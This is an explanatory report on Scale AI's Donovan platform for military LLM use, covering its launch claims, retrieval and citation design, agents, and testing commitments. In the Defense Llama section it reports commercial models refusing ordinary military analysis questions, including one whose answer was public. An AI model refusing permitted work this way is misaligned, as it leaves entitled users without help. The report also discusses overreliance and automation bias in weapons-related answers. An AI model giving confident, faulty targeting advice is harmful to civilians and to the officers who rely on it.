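# Scale AI's Donovan: The May 2023 Defense Launch and Its Responsible-Use Claims

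## What Scale AI announced in May 2023

Donovan is a software platform that lets American military and intelligence staff ask questions about their own documents in ordinary English and get written answers. Scale AI, a San Francisco company, launched it on 10 May 2023 and named the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps as its first user. The answers come from large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Donovan hosts several such models but is not one itself, a distinction Scale blurred at the launch. That day, Scale published a press release about the Army deployment and a letter from its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Newspapers and Wang later repeated claims from these texts.

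### The company and the technology

Wang and Lucy Guo founded Scale in 2016 to label data, according to a Washington Post profile carried by Stars and Stripes (2023). At first the company was neither a defense contractor nor a maker of AI models. Image-recognition systems learn from pictures in which someone has already labeled objects such as trucks and pedestrians, and Scale hired contractors around the world to do the labeling. Language models later brought the company much more labeling work. By May 2024, spending on generative AI drove 90% of its business, Fortune (2024) reported.

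A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text and answers by predicting likely words, one after another. Its answers are fluent but can be false, because a likely sentence is not always true. Developers usually train the model further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare several answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer, and the developer uses those choices to make the model's answers more like the preferred ones. The method needs a lot of paid human judgment, which Scale sells. Jeans and Cai reported in *Defense Contractor Scale AI Quietly Scrapped Deal With Chinese-Owned TikTok*, a Forbes investigation, that demand for this work helped triple Scale's annualized revenue, from about $250 million in early 2022 to $750 million in late 2023.

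The government business was much smaller. It began in 2020 with a contract worth around $100 million over four years for work on Project Maven, the Pentagon program for analyzing drone footage that Google had left after its employees protested. In January 2022 Scale announced a second award of $249 million, which the Post profile treated as a contract Scale had won. Jeans and Cai found that 70 other companies were eligible for the same money and that Scale had so far received none of it. Like the Donovan release, the 2022 announcement left out something important.

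Wang stopped running Scale in 2025, when he left for Meta after it invested $14.3 billion in the company. Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026) reported that Scale had hired Francis deSouza as chief executive. The launch texts therefore show what Scale said under Wang, but may not reflect its current policy.

A classified network is a government computer network kept separate from the public internet, where only people with a security clearance may handle secret material. Staff on such a network can't open a commercial chatbot in a browser; someone has to install the model on the network and get permission to run it. A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends, while a person formally makes the decision. For example, in a Donovan demonstration described in the Stars and Stripes article, the chatbot flags a suspicious Chinese vessel near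 Taiwan and offers an officer ways to learn more, such as a flyover or recent satellite images. Image-recognition software then finds high radiation, and the officer passes the information up the chain of command and sends a drone to investigate.

### The press release

In the release, Scale said it "is deploying" the first LLM on a classified network, for the XVIII Airborne Corps. The corps is an Army headquarters at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, whose troops must be ready to deploy anywhere at short notice. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which coordinates AI across the department, was a partner in the launch.

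Scale's main figure was the 100,000 pages of live data that Donovan was taking in for the corps. Ohio State University's *Donovan* (2023) preserves a copy of the company's early product description, which suggests that those pages may have included emails, intelligence reports, orders and satellite imagery, held wherever the customer keeps them. Scale would then adapt a language model to the customer's needs, and staff would question it through a chat window. The figure measures the volume of data, not how often the answers were right or how many soldiers were asking questions.

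Speed was the main selling point. Scale promised that operators could "understand, plan, and act in minutes instead of weeks", and that staff would need no training or coding experience. The release also had a more concrete example, the air tasking order, which is the document that assigns aircraft to missions. Scale put the current cycle at three days and claimed that Donovan could cut it to hours. These are quite different promises. Going from three days to a few hours is perhaps a twentyfold gain, while going from weeks to minutes would be a gain of a thousandfold or more. (Whether anyone achieved either is a matter for the record of later deployments.)

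The release also included a statement from Colonel Joe O'Callaghan of the corps about Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the corps tries out AI and data tools with the other services. *America's Contingency Corps leverages data to advance joint force readiness* (Hurd and Fuentes, 2023), the Army's account from the same month, describes the sixth round, a live-fire exercise in identifying and hitting targets held earlier that year across North Carolina, Georgia, Utah and Florida. An Air Force officer who took part said that AI was extracting usable data from a scan, so no team had to measure it by hand, and that this cut the time between detection and strike. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*, a Georgetown University study based on interviews with current and former members of the corps, among others, covers both Scarlet Dragon and the Maven Smart System, the software that grew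 out of Project Maven.

Donovan's first named user was a headquarters already known for using AI to speed up targeting, so a summary or suggested plan from Donovan could end up close to a decision about force. That would not be true of a customer that wanted help with its personnel files. The headquarters' use of AI does not make Donovan a targeting tool, and Hurd and Fuentes, who published their account 13 days after the launch, mention neither Donovan nor Scale.

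O'Callaghan reportedly objected to the release. According to Jeans and Cai, he told Scale executives after publication that they had overstated the partnership. Their sources said that Scale had no access to the corps' air tasking orders at the time, and that nobody had cleared Donovan for the "critical use cases" that Scale had advertised. John Brennan, who ran Scale's public sector business, said the company stood by the release but he could not comment on contractual agreements. The sources are anonymous and the Defense Department did not respond to questions about the corps, so this is not proof. But the complaint is specific, and Brennan did not address it. If the sources are right, the air tasking order example described a possible future use of Donovan that relied on data it did not yet have.

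### Wang's letter

Wang made the strategic case the same day in Scale AI's *A letter from our CEO* (2023). It opens with a long quotation from J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. Oppenheimer argued that bombs able to destroy ten square miles, and cheap for anyone who wanted them, had shifted the advantage from defense to attack, and that this change in quantity had changed the nature of the world. Wang argued that AI is now doing the same, and that it will define the next era of war and deterrence as the bomb defined the last.

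The passage is an odd basis for a product launch because, taken alone, it reads as a warning about a cheap weapon that favors the aggressor. Wang concluded that "the only solution to the AI War" was for the United States to accelerate military AI and integrate it rapidly into warfighting. He wrote that Scale had paid for Donovan's development itself to achieve "AI overmatch" ("overmatch" is a military term for an advantage so large that the opponent cannot compete). The section on Donovan is headed "Ammunition in the AI War". By October 2023 Wang was using the same metaphor for data, which suited Scale's data-labelling business.

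The letter reveals more about what Donovan was supposed to produce. Wang listed summary reports and "COAs", or courses of action, the alternative plans a military staff draws up for its commander to choose from. A tool that drafts these plans does more than find documents, because it can influence which options the commander sees.

In the same letter, Wang launched a second product, the Enterprise Generative AI Platform (EGP), for businesses. He acknowledged "substantial safety, security, and performance challenges" in business use. EGP customers could keep their data inside their own cloud environment. Scale would use RLHF and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, to keep the model's outputs in line with the customer's policies and brand. The section on Donovan has no comparable discussion of safety, including how Scale would keep Donovan in line with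 the rules of engagement.

Some of this is probably due to marketing, since a company might use the same methods on both products and advertise them only to the buyers who ask. Near the end, Wang also listed explainability and auditability among the problems any organization must solve, and presented both platforms as the answer. He made this general claim of trustworthiness without describing a safeguard.

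A rival's testimony suggests that Scale's announcement did not simply reflect how defense companies talked about AI that spring. Three weeks before the launch, Sankar (2023), in *Testimony Before the Senate Armed Services Subcommittee on Cybersecurity*, made much the same case for Palantir, a large supplier of data software to the military. Like Scale, he invoked Oppenheimer and the Manhattan Project and warned about falling behind China. But he also asked for continuous testing and a reliable audit trail, and argued that the best technology should "augment rather than replace human intelligence". Senators expect that sort of language more than customers do, and it is easy to say. Still, the testimony shows that a company could include both urgency about China and a few sentences on responsible use in one document.

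In its two launch texts, Scale sets no limits on what Donovan may be used for and does not promise that a person will review its output before anyone acts on it. Scale does assume in both that operators will ask the questions, analysts will read the answers, and commanders will decide. That assumption is weaker than a commitment to human oversight, meaning a person's real ability to check, reject or correct a system's output before anyone acts on it. An officer who receives a plan in minutes, drawn from 100,000 pages that nobody could read in that time, is formally in charge of the decision but may have little means of checking the plan. Scale's later statements go further on this point, but they are not evidence of what it committed to in May 2023.

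### The claim to be first

Scale worded its best-known claim differently each time. In the release, Scale wrote that it "is deploying" the first LLM on a classified network, which describes work in progress. In the letter, Wang called Donovan "the first LLM deployed on a classified network for the XVIII Airborne Corps", which suggests the deployment was finished. His phrase could mean the first on any classified network or only the first for this corps. Seven weeks later, the notice for a company webinar, Scale AI's *Donovan* (2023), used the weaker phrase "one of the first LLMs deployed on a classified network". In a later written statement to the Senate, Wang again called Donovan the first LLM on a US government classified network, without qualification. The Post profile of October 2023 repeated the claim as fact and gave no source.

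There is little outside evidence on whether Scale was first. Sankar told senators in April 2023 that many military uses of LLMs "are going to require classified models", which is consistent with nobody having deployed one yet. However, he was talking about models trained on the Pentagon's own data, not ordinary commercial models running on a classified network. On 28 April, AI News (2023) described Palantir's new AI Platform as able to deploy LLMs on classified networks. This shows that Scale had a close competitor, but not that Palantir had a model running for a customer before Scale did.

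Agencies also do not normally announce what they run on secret networks, so an intelligence agency could have installed a language model in early 2023 without telling Scale or anyone else. "Deployed" could mean either a trial with a few users or a system that a whole department has approved. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude had until recently been one of the only LLMs approved for the Defense Department's classified networks, under an arrangement that dates from 2024. That report would be compatible with a limited trial at one corps in 2023.

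Scale described Donovan as the first LLM on a classified network. It may well have been, but an accurate account would attribute the claim to Scale and date it. In a December 2026 post on Scale's blog, *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*, Fenkell (2026) wrote that the company's systems "have run on classified networks for years", which is easier to defend.

### The rules in force at the time

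Scale's silence on limits did not leave Donovan without rules, because the Pentagon had its own. In February 2020 it adopted five ethical principles for AI, and the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* makes clear that they apply to combat and noncombat uses alike. A document assistant is therefore covered. In short, the principles are:

- **Responsible:** personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI they develop and use.
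- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** the relevant staff understand the technology, and its methods and data sources are open to audit.
- **Reliable:** each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests it for those uses throughout its life.
- **Governable:** the department can detect unintended behavior and switch off a system that shows it.

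These duties fall on the department and its personnel, so the Army and the CDAO had to meet them, whatever Scale wrote in its marketing. The fourth principle calls for testing a system for its well-defined uses, which is hard to do for a tool that Wang advertised as a way to make sense of "any aspect of the real world".

The stricter rule was Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense had reissued in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Most such weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. Weapons under the directive must also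 go through realistic testing, and the services must certify that operators have been trained, whereas Scale was offering Donovan as a product that needed no training.

Donovan falls largely outside these rules because the directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems. Software that summarizes reports and drafts plans does not select targets or fire weapons. However, the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapon systems that use autonomy to cue potential targets to an operator or to prioritize targets already selected. If the Army connected Donovan to a weapon system for either purpose, the combination could come under the directive's rules on design and testing. It would still not need the senior review, provided a person chose the targets. Wang's letter does not describe such a connection.

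Some analysts think this boundary is in the wrong place. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the directive should cover both munitions and the software that commands them. The proposed definition still requires the software to select and engage targets without further human intervention, so it would not cover Donovan as Scale announced it, even if a staff officer followed a bad recommendation.

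A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, noted the order in a letter of concern to the defense secretary, and DefenseScoop (2026) reported a 90-day deadline. The January 2023 text is the right standard for judging the launch, but it may not apply to how the military uses Donovan now.

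## How Donovan produces an answer, and the safeguards in its design

In the demonstration that the Washington Post reported in October 2023, Donovan flags a suspicious Chinese vessel near Taiwan. Scale's user guides explain how the platform would answer an officer who then asked what intelligence there is on the ship. Most of the process takes place before the model starts writing.

### From documents to an answer

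According to Scale AI's *Donovan Quickstart Guide*, users first upload text files, PDFs, slides and tables, or connect Donovan to cloud storage. They must give each file a classification label, and they group the files into "knowledge bases". For the vessel, these might hold naval intelligence reports and shipping records.

Donovan then splits each document into passages and converts each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages about similar things get similar numbers. Scale AI's developer guide calls this step crucial because Donovan cannot search a document without it.

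Government files can be hard for software to read. Reducto's *Scaling Beyond Annotation* (2025) describes orders and intelligence briefs with handwriting, charts, labeled maps and poor scans, each of which used to need a separate fix from Scale's engineers. Reducto sells the software that replaced those fixes, so its account of the improvement is advertising, but one of Scale's engineers describes the original problem. If Donovan can't read the scan of a port log, the log never reaches the model, and the officer may not know it is missing.

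When the officer asks about the ship, Donovan looks for the passages closest in meaning to the question. Systems of this kind usually turn the question into an embedding too, and measure closeness by the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, treated as vectors **a** and **b**:

cos θ = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

A score near 1 means the passage and the question are about much the same thing, and a score near 0 means they have little in common. Donovan gives the highest-scoring passages to the language model along with the question. This method, retrieval-augmented generation, lets a model use reports that weren't in its training data. But the score measures similarity, not truth or importance, so an old report about the ship could outrank a recent correction.

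The officer can also choose which model writes the answer. An early version of Scale's product page listed OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Cohere's Command and Meta's Llama 2 as options. If the officer selects no documents, Donovan skips retrieval and the model answers from its training alone. Scale's developers' guide suggests this for creative writing and general tasks, but it would work poorly for questions about a particular ship.

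Even when given the right passages, a model can add something they do not contain. In November 2026, a sample screen on Scale's product page compared two models and gave the larger one a "hallucination rate" of 0.14 and the smaller one 0.24. Scale describes no test behind these figures, so they are probably illustrative. If they are shares of answers, 0.14 would mean that the larger model makes something up in about one answer in seven.

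Finally, Donovan attaches citations. It records where each cited passage begins and ends, and the officer can click through to the original.

### Where the officer decides

In the Post's account, carried by Stars and Stripes, a person makes two decisions. The officer first picks one of the ways Donovan lists to learn more about the vessel, then decides to send a drone after the software finds high radiation in the images.

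Donovan has already narrowed both decisions by singling out this vessel and listing the options. The officer can reject every option but would then have to think of an alternative unaided, and has no easy way to notice a second ship that Donovan failed to flag.

The radiation finding is even harder to judge, because ordinary satellite photographs don't record nuclear radiation. The software may have used a heat sensor, or Scale may have invented the detail to improve the demonstration. In a real case, an officer would need to know what the sensor had measured before deciding whether it justified using a drone, and a one-line alert doesn't include that information.

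### What the safeguards can and cannot do

Citations are the most useful safeguard in Donovan's design, and it seems to have had them from the beginning. Scale's two launch texts describe no specific safeguard for Donovan, but Scale promised answers "transparently linked to authoritative sources" in a preview build of its website. The build dates from around the time of the launch, since its *Defense* page lists a conference on 8–11 May 2023 as upcoming.

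A citation lets the officer open the source and check whether it supports the answer, which should catch many invented facts. But the model can still draw the wrong conclusion from a genuine source. For example, Donovan might report that the ship is carrying weapons and cite a report that it left a naval port with its tracking signal off. The cited report could be genuine and Donovan's summary of it exact, but the ship could still have no weapons on board. A citation also can't show the officer which documents the retrieval step missed. Ohio State University's note on Donovan therefore claimed too much when it said that access to sources allowed for "full transparency".

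Reading every source also takes time, which reduces the savings Scale advertised when it said Donovan could do in minutes what used to take weeks. An officer who skips them all to save time loses the protection that checking provides.

Scale nevertheless seems to have relied on citations for a second purpose, preventing overreliance, which is when people trust a model's output too much. In March 2024 it gave a presentation to special operations staff on a Pentagon AI course in Florida. The journalist Jack Poulson found that the contractor running the course had left its materials open to search engines, and he published the slides in *'Your AI is Your Rifle'*. The Defense Department confirmed that the materials came from its training. The deck (Scale AI, 2024) lists Scale's preventive measures for ten security risks identified by OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software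 weaknesses. Going by the order of the slide, Scale's measure against overreliance is that Donovan's answers "ground all insights in facts" through the citations feature.

Citations are a weak safeguard against overreliance, which is closely related to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. The Post article mentioned studies in which people followed authoritative-sounding machines over their own judgment. A citation helps only readers who are already suspicious enough to open it. It might even make other readers more trusting, because an answer with sources attached looks as though somebody has checked it. An experiment could settle whether this happens with Donovan's users, but Scale cites none in the slides. The slides also list "support targeting" and "decision support, especially in crisis" among Donovan's uses, and a crisis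 is when people have the least time to open the sources.

Another risk on the slide is excessive agency, which means giving a model so much freedom to act that its mistakes do damage. The slide's measure against it is to isolate the application in a controlled environment. Isolation protects secrets, since data can stay on the classified network where the military stores it. It also keeps the software away from outside systems, but it doesn't protect systems inside the network, which may matter most in a headquarters. Isolation also can't improve anyone's judgment or correct a wrong answer.

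Isolation may even make wrong answers more likely. According to Reducto, Scale's public sector team had to work with limited computing power and the small set of models authorized for isolated networks. An organization that has to use a smaller model than it could elsewhere may get more errors in exchange for better secrecy, which can be sensible, but the buyer should know about the tradeoff.

Scale also advertised RLHF, which trains a model on people's preferences between answers. In its launch release, reprinted as Defence Industries' *Scale Ai Partners With Xviii Airborne Corps For First Llm Deployment* (2023), Scale said that Donovan used RLHF to keep improving. The 2024 deck is clearer about what the method does. In it, Scale lists what a model learns from each stage of training, and for RLHF it lists "quality" but not information or skills. In the deck's example, two answers to a request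 for children's films recommend mostly the same ones, and the preferred answer is shorter and easier to read on a phone.

That lesson is harmless when it's about movies, but it matters in intelligence work because RLHF depends on the judgment of the people choosing between answers. They can reward accuracy if they can check the facts. Otherwise, they will tend to reward answers that sound right, and the model will learn to produce more of them.

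Scale gives its frankest warning in *Chat with Datasets*, its instructions to users. The document is undated, but the model on its sample screen came out in the month of the launch. Scale advises users to write precise questions to reduce hallucinations. Its example of a bad prompt tells the model to act as a squadron commander and write an operations order for next week. Scale explains that the model has no true understanding of military operations or a commander's responsibilities, so the result would probably be inaccurate or nonsensical unless it drew on related documents. This advice is in tension with the launch texts, in which Scale promised that staff would need no training and that Donovan would draft courses of action.

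### Defense Llama and the problem of refusals

The model sometimes refused to answer, because developers train commercial models to refuse requests that look harmful, as many military questions do. In DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users*, Dan Tadross, Scale's head of federal delivery and a Marine Corps reservist, said that such limits made sense for the general public. But the models kept refusing after Scale had installed them on secure networks for approved officials. Tadross said that an officer in an exercise who gets the reply "You should seek a diplomatic solution" will slam the laptop closed.

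Scale's solution was its own version of Meta's Llama 3, offered only inside Donovan. Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024) announced the model on 4 November. Meta's terms had banned military use of Llama until the company changed its policy that same day. Scale trained the model further on example answers, using military doctrine, international humanitarian law (the rules that protect civilians and limit how wars are fought) and policies meant to fit the Pentagon's ethical principles. It then used RLHF to adjust the tone, with examples based on the intelligence community's style guides.

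Tadross compared Defense Llama with a commercial model for DefenseScoop. When he asked what tactics Iran had used against coalition forces, the commercial model refused to answer and Defense Llama wrote several paragraphs. The refusal seems to have protected no one, since an analyst could find much of the answer in a newspaper. He also asked which weapon to use against a hardened building close to a civilian facility. The commercial model apologized and recommended looking elsewhere, while Defense Llama gave a long answer with factors to consider, including the distance to the civilians.

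A refusal in the second case is more defensible because, though crude, it sends the officer back to the specialists responsible for answering the question. Once Scale removes that safeguard, the officer has to recognize a bad answer without that help. Training on humanitarian law may lead the model to raise the right concerns more often, but a model can reproduce legal language and still misjudge a case. Scale said in the announcement that the training enabled "accurate, meaningful, and relevant responses" but gave no figures. It added on a later product page, *Fine-Tuned LLMs for Defense*, that it tests these models on its own benchmarks for domain knowledge and government terminology, though a model could do well on terminology and still give dangerous advice.

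Tadross said that a chatty, social-media style "doesn't instill a lot of confidence" in a response, so Scale trained the model to write in a way that officers would find more credible. The more official tone makes reports easier to use, but it doesn't make the answers more accurate. It could therefore encourage overreliance, which Scale had listed as a risk eight months earlier.

An advertisement on Scale's Defense Llama website showed an imaginary user asking which guided bombs could destroy a concrete building while minimizing collateral damage, and the model recommending several. Later that November, The Intercept showed the advertisement to four specialists: Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force targeting officer; Trevor Ball, a former Army bomb disposal technician; N.R. Jenzen-Jones, who directs the consultancy Armament Research Services; and Jessica Dorsey, a law professor at Utrecht University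 who studies automated warfare.

Ball and Jenzen-Jones found factual errors about the weapons, but the bigger complaint was that the model had answered at all. A trained planner would have questioned the request, because the user had described the building only as concrete and, by specifying a type of bomb, had already ruled out the weapons generally used to limit civilian harm. Dorsey called the simplistic approach dangerous and noted that choosing a guided bomb does not in itself mean less harm to civilians. Non-specialists would have the most reason to ask a chatbot, and Jenzen-Jones thought the answer would be most dangerous for them because they would be less likely to question the technical details.

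Scale replied that the example was hypothetical. Its spokesperson, Heather Horniak, said it only showed that a model customized for defense could respond to military questions, and called it "ridiculous" to treat the example as the output of a deployed system. After The Intercept asked for comment, Scale added a small caption to the image that read "for demo purposes only".

Horniak had a point, because the experts judged an advertisement rather than the working model. The answer that DefenseScoop saw to a similar question apparently covered some of the considerations that the advertised one left out. The episode therefore can't establish how accurate Defense Llama was. Bryant also said that no American targeting cell was using a language model like this to choose weapons. Still, Scale advertised a model it described as accurate with a confident and faulty answer about an airstrike, and outside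 experts had to point out the faults.

In practice, a headquarters has such experts. Bryant described strike planning as the work of a team that reaches a decision together. Tadross, however, hoped the technology would let fewer people at headquarters do the "grunt work" of pulling data together, and help those who remained decide faster. Some of that work is surely tedious, but the people who do it also notice errors in the data, and a smaller staff would have fewer chances to catch a model's mistake.

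Other developers have since moved in the same direction. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September 2026 the Pentagon had begun to deploy leading models tuned for military use.

### From chat assistant to agents

An agent is a model that works toward a goal over several steps, using other software, without needing a new question from a person each time. According to the launch-era preview build, Donovan could already use tools and query databases. By the product's first anniversary in May 2024, Scale AI reported that Donovan could turn a plain-English question into a request to another system and write up the reply. Scale also planned versions that would imitate particular specialists, such as imagery analysts. In September 2025, GovCon Wire described Donovan as a platform for deploying "mission-tailored AI agents".

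The November 2026 product page is almost entirely about agents. Staff who cannot code can build one by choosing its data, model and written instructions, and connecting it to existing systems. They can also pick from a catalog that includes agents for analyzing artillery capabilities and writing operational reports. Scale calls these "SI" (Super Intelligence) agents. The August version of the page called them AI agents in otherwise nearly identical text, so the new name does not reflect a new ability.

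The promise of traceability has changed more. Around the launch it meant citations, but it now means "transparent detailed reasoning" that helps users understand an agent's steps and resources. Donovan can still cite its sources, and a record of the steps could be very useful when something goes wrong. But a model's explanation of its reasoning is also generated text, and it may not match how the model reached its answer. An officer can check a citation against a document but often has nothing comparable for checking an explanation.

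Errors can also build up. If an agent takes five steps, each with a 90% chance of being right, and mistakes are independent and uncorrected, it will get all five right only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The 90% is an assumption, but not a harsh one. Hisham Mohamed writes in *The Anatomy of AI Deployment*, a November 2026 post on Scale's blog, that carefully revising a model's instructions typically raises its score on a test set from around 70% to the high 80s or low 90s. A well-built agent would do better than 59% if it checked its own work or a person checked it partway through.

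Mohamed also writes that people make the final call on permits, approvals and entitlements. These are civilian examples, and they place the human decision at the end of the process. In the Taiwan demonstration, the officer first chose how to gather more information and only later saw the radiation finding. An agent with access to the imagery could make that first choice, run the image recognition and deliver a finished report recommending a drone. The officer would still formally decide whether to send the drone, but would make one decision instead of two, and only after the agent had interpreted the imagery.

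Scale's product page lists monitoring, guardrails and red-teaming among the building blocks of its agents. It does not describe any point at which an agent must stop and wait for approval. A headquarters that wanted an officer to approve the imagery search would apparently have to build that pause into the agent.

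## Scale's claims about responsible use, and the debate over them

Scale has said much more about testing AI than about who must approve its output. When Wang talked about safety, he usually recommended test and evaluation, a service Scale also sells. Test and evaluation means measuring a system's performance and failures before and during use.

### What Scale promised, and when

On 18 July 2023, ten weeks after the launch, Wang testified at a House hearing on AI in warfare. He called the Pentagon's ethical principles "great" and said the remaining problem was implementation, according to the transcript, *Man and Machine* (House Armed Services Committee, 2024). He wanted testing to be standard in procurement, so that every AI system the Pentagon deployed would have to follow the principles. Another witness, Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute, was less strict, saying that guardrails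 mattered but should not be a hurdle to clear before starting.

Matt Gaetz, a Florida Republican, then asked what the core principles of such tests would be. In a one-sentence written reply, Wang named no principles but said he looked forward to working on a "comprehensive, risk-based, test and evaluation framework".

Haniyeh Mahmoudian, an AI ethicist at the software company DataRobot, made the clearest call for human oversight. She said that an AI could recommend a movie unsupervised but that people must make any decision that could be lethal. Gaetz suggested that this would limit how widely the military could use AI. Mahmoudian disagreed, arguing that a good review process can be repeated for each new system. Wang did not address the point, but told Gaetz that Donovan could "assist in key decision-making" and that the military was already using it in planning exercises.

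In a policy paper for federal agencies, *Framework for Successful Government AI Adoption*, Scale AI (2023) recommended "a risk-based approach to Test and Evaluation with human oversight". This meant that people would oversee the testing, and Scale did not add that an officer must review an answer before acting on it. Scale still wanted the government to require testing for any LLM on its networks, with a stricter standard for mission-critical intelligence analysis than for routine reports. Scale advertised Donovan for intelligence work, so Donovan should have had to meet the stricter standard. But Scale asked agencies to set and enforce the standard, and did not commit itself to meeting one.

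On 12 September 2023, Scale and seven other companies signed voluntary commitments that outsiders could check more easily than Scale's other promises. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies agreed to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and to report publicly on the systems' capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses.

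It is unclear whether these commitments cover Donovan, which mostly runs other companies' models and is not for sale to the public. The case for covering Defense Llama is stronger because Scale trained it, but Scale announced it without test figures. Donovan's product page in November 2026 listed no inappropriate uses. The White House gave biosecurity and cybersecurity as its examples of major risks. This fits the argument by Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) in *Mind the Gap* that the focus on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons had crowded out discussion of how militaries already use AI for intelligence, surveillance and targeting.

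In his *Written Statement* to the Senate in December 2023, Wang (2023) asked Congress to require risk-based tests before deployment and to spend $100 million on them. He also asked for $500 million to prepare government data for AI. Scale sells both services, so following this advice would have brought it business, though that doesn't make the advice wrong.

Wang also wrote that testing was standard for nearly all Pentagon platforms "but does not yet exist for AI". According to Scale, Donovan had reached a classified network seven months earlier. Either Scale had deployed Donovan before the tests it considered essential existed, or someone had tested it in a way Wang did not count.

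Scale's most direct claim about Donovan and ethics is on its product page. In August 2026, the page described Scale's catalog of agents as "aligned with DoD AI ethics principles". By November, this had become "DoW ethics principles", for the Department of War, the Pentagon's new name. Scale had changed "AI" to "SI" elsewhere, but here it dropped the word. The new wording makes it less clear which principles Scale means, though this looks like careless editing rather than a change of policy.

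Scale does not explain how it judged the alignment. The principles bind the department and its staff, who cannot fulfill them by buying a product. Software can make those duties easier to carry out, for example by keeping records for auditors to inspect.

| Date | What Scale said | Kind of claim | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | AI should pass tests against the Pentagon's principles | Value statement | Nobody, since Scale named no test |
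| 2023 | Government should require testing of every LLM on its networks | Value statement | Nobody, since the duty would fall on agencies |
| September 2023 | Outside testing and public reports on limitations | Checkable commitment, if it covers Donovan | Anyone could look for the reports; the outside testers could confirm the tests |
| December 2023 | Congress should require testing before deployment | Value statement | Nobody, for the same reason as the 2023 framework |
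| February 2024 | Scale will build LLM tests for the CDAO | Checkable commitment | The CDAO; Scale did not promise to publish results |
| August and November 2026 | Agents are "aligned with" ethics principles | Value statement | Nobody, unless Scale explains its criteria |
| August and November 2026 | Donovan includes model comparison, monitoring and guardrails | Description of features | Customers with access |

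### How the Pentagon tests were to work

The CDAO hired Scale for one year to develop a way of testing language models, according to DefenseScoop's *Scale AI to set the Pentagon’s path for testing* (2024). Testing an image-recognition model is fairly simple. The tester holds back some labeled pictures of cats and dogs, shows them to the model and counts the mistakes. A language model is harder to grade because it can give several accurate answers to one question, and small differences in wording can change their meaning.

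Scale's solution was to have Defense Department insiders help write questions and reference answers. Several layers of reviewers would check that each answer was as good as one from a competent person in the military. The question-and-answer pairs would form "holdout" datasets, which testers keep out of a model's training so that it cannot memorize the answers. Scale would then test existing models on them, scoring qualities such as truthfulness and knowledge of the world.

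The scores would go into model cards, short documents describing what a model is good for and how well it performs. Officials also wanted to automate the tests for new models and eventually receive a warning when a model operated outside the areas they had tested. In its release, Scale AI said it would combine the benchmark scores with feedback from users. Its example of a military task was organizing the findings of after-action reports, the reviews that units write after an operation or exercise. Drafting a battle plan is riskier, and Scale did not say whether the tests would cover it.

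Scale had several interests in the outcome of the tests. It sold Donovan, and the results could affect which models the Pentagon considered ready. It also supplied data or testing to OpenAI, Meta and other developers whose models it might have to evaluate. Less than nine months later, it announced its own military model, Defense Llama.

In DefenseScoop's account of the Defense Llama demonstration, Tadross said the model stemmed in part from Scale's testing and other experiments with military commands and the Marine Corps University. He did not say that Scale had trained it on the CDAO's questions. Building a product to fix a problem found in testing is sensible, but a holdout test is only meaningful if the developer has not seen it. A company that both writes the test and trains a model therefore needs to keep the two teams apart. Neither Scale's release nor DefenseScoop's report on the contract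 mentions such a separation.

The conflict of interest could matter even if everyone is honest, because people tend to test for what they already think is important. Scale said that its metrics would identify models that gave good results "using DoD terminology", which it also trains its defense models to do. A rival's model might reason better but score worse because it uses different terminology.

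Neither Scale nor the Pentagon addressed the conflict in the release or in DefenseScoop's report. The best defense of the arrangement is that people from the department would help write and review the answers, and that Scale had more experience with this work than most companies. That helps, but it would help more if a second organization reran the tests. The Pentagon could also publish the scores while keeping the questions secret. Scale promised neither, and Wang gave no results when he discussed the framework in CSIS's *Scale AI’s Alexandr Wang on Securing U.S. AI Leadership* (2025). His interviewer noted that the US AI Safety Institute had chosen Scale that February as its first outside evaluator of AI models.

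Other companies are in the same position as Scale. The Intercept's *AI giants work hand in hand with the Pentagon, contracts reveal* describes contracts under which other AI developers were to forecast the risks of their own products. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the reasoning behind them dubious. In DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, she also noted that the Pentagon had cut its operational testing office in half. That office would be an obvious choice to check a contractor's tests.

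### Speed and human judgment

Even an excellent benchmark would not measure automation bias, because it tests a model's answers rather than how people respond to them. User feedback might not reveal the bias either, because someone who trusts a wrong answer will probably report being satisfied.

The most detailed treatment of this problem that names Donovan is *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, by Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024). They reviewed military decision-support systems, relying largely on company and government statements because they lacked exact information about how each system worked. They advise commanders to ask what a system is for, whether its data supports its conclusions, and how people will use it.

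They contrast narrow tools with chatbots. A program that calculates what a sniper can see from a hilltop has one task, so an army can test it thoroughly. Some early LLM demonstrations showed something like an all-purpose "battle buddy" that could identify enemy units, analyze intelligence, draft plans and send orders to a drone, and nobody can easily test all of that. Talking to the software in ordinary English also encourages people to treat it as a companion and give it tasks nobody has tested.

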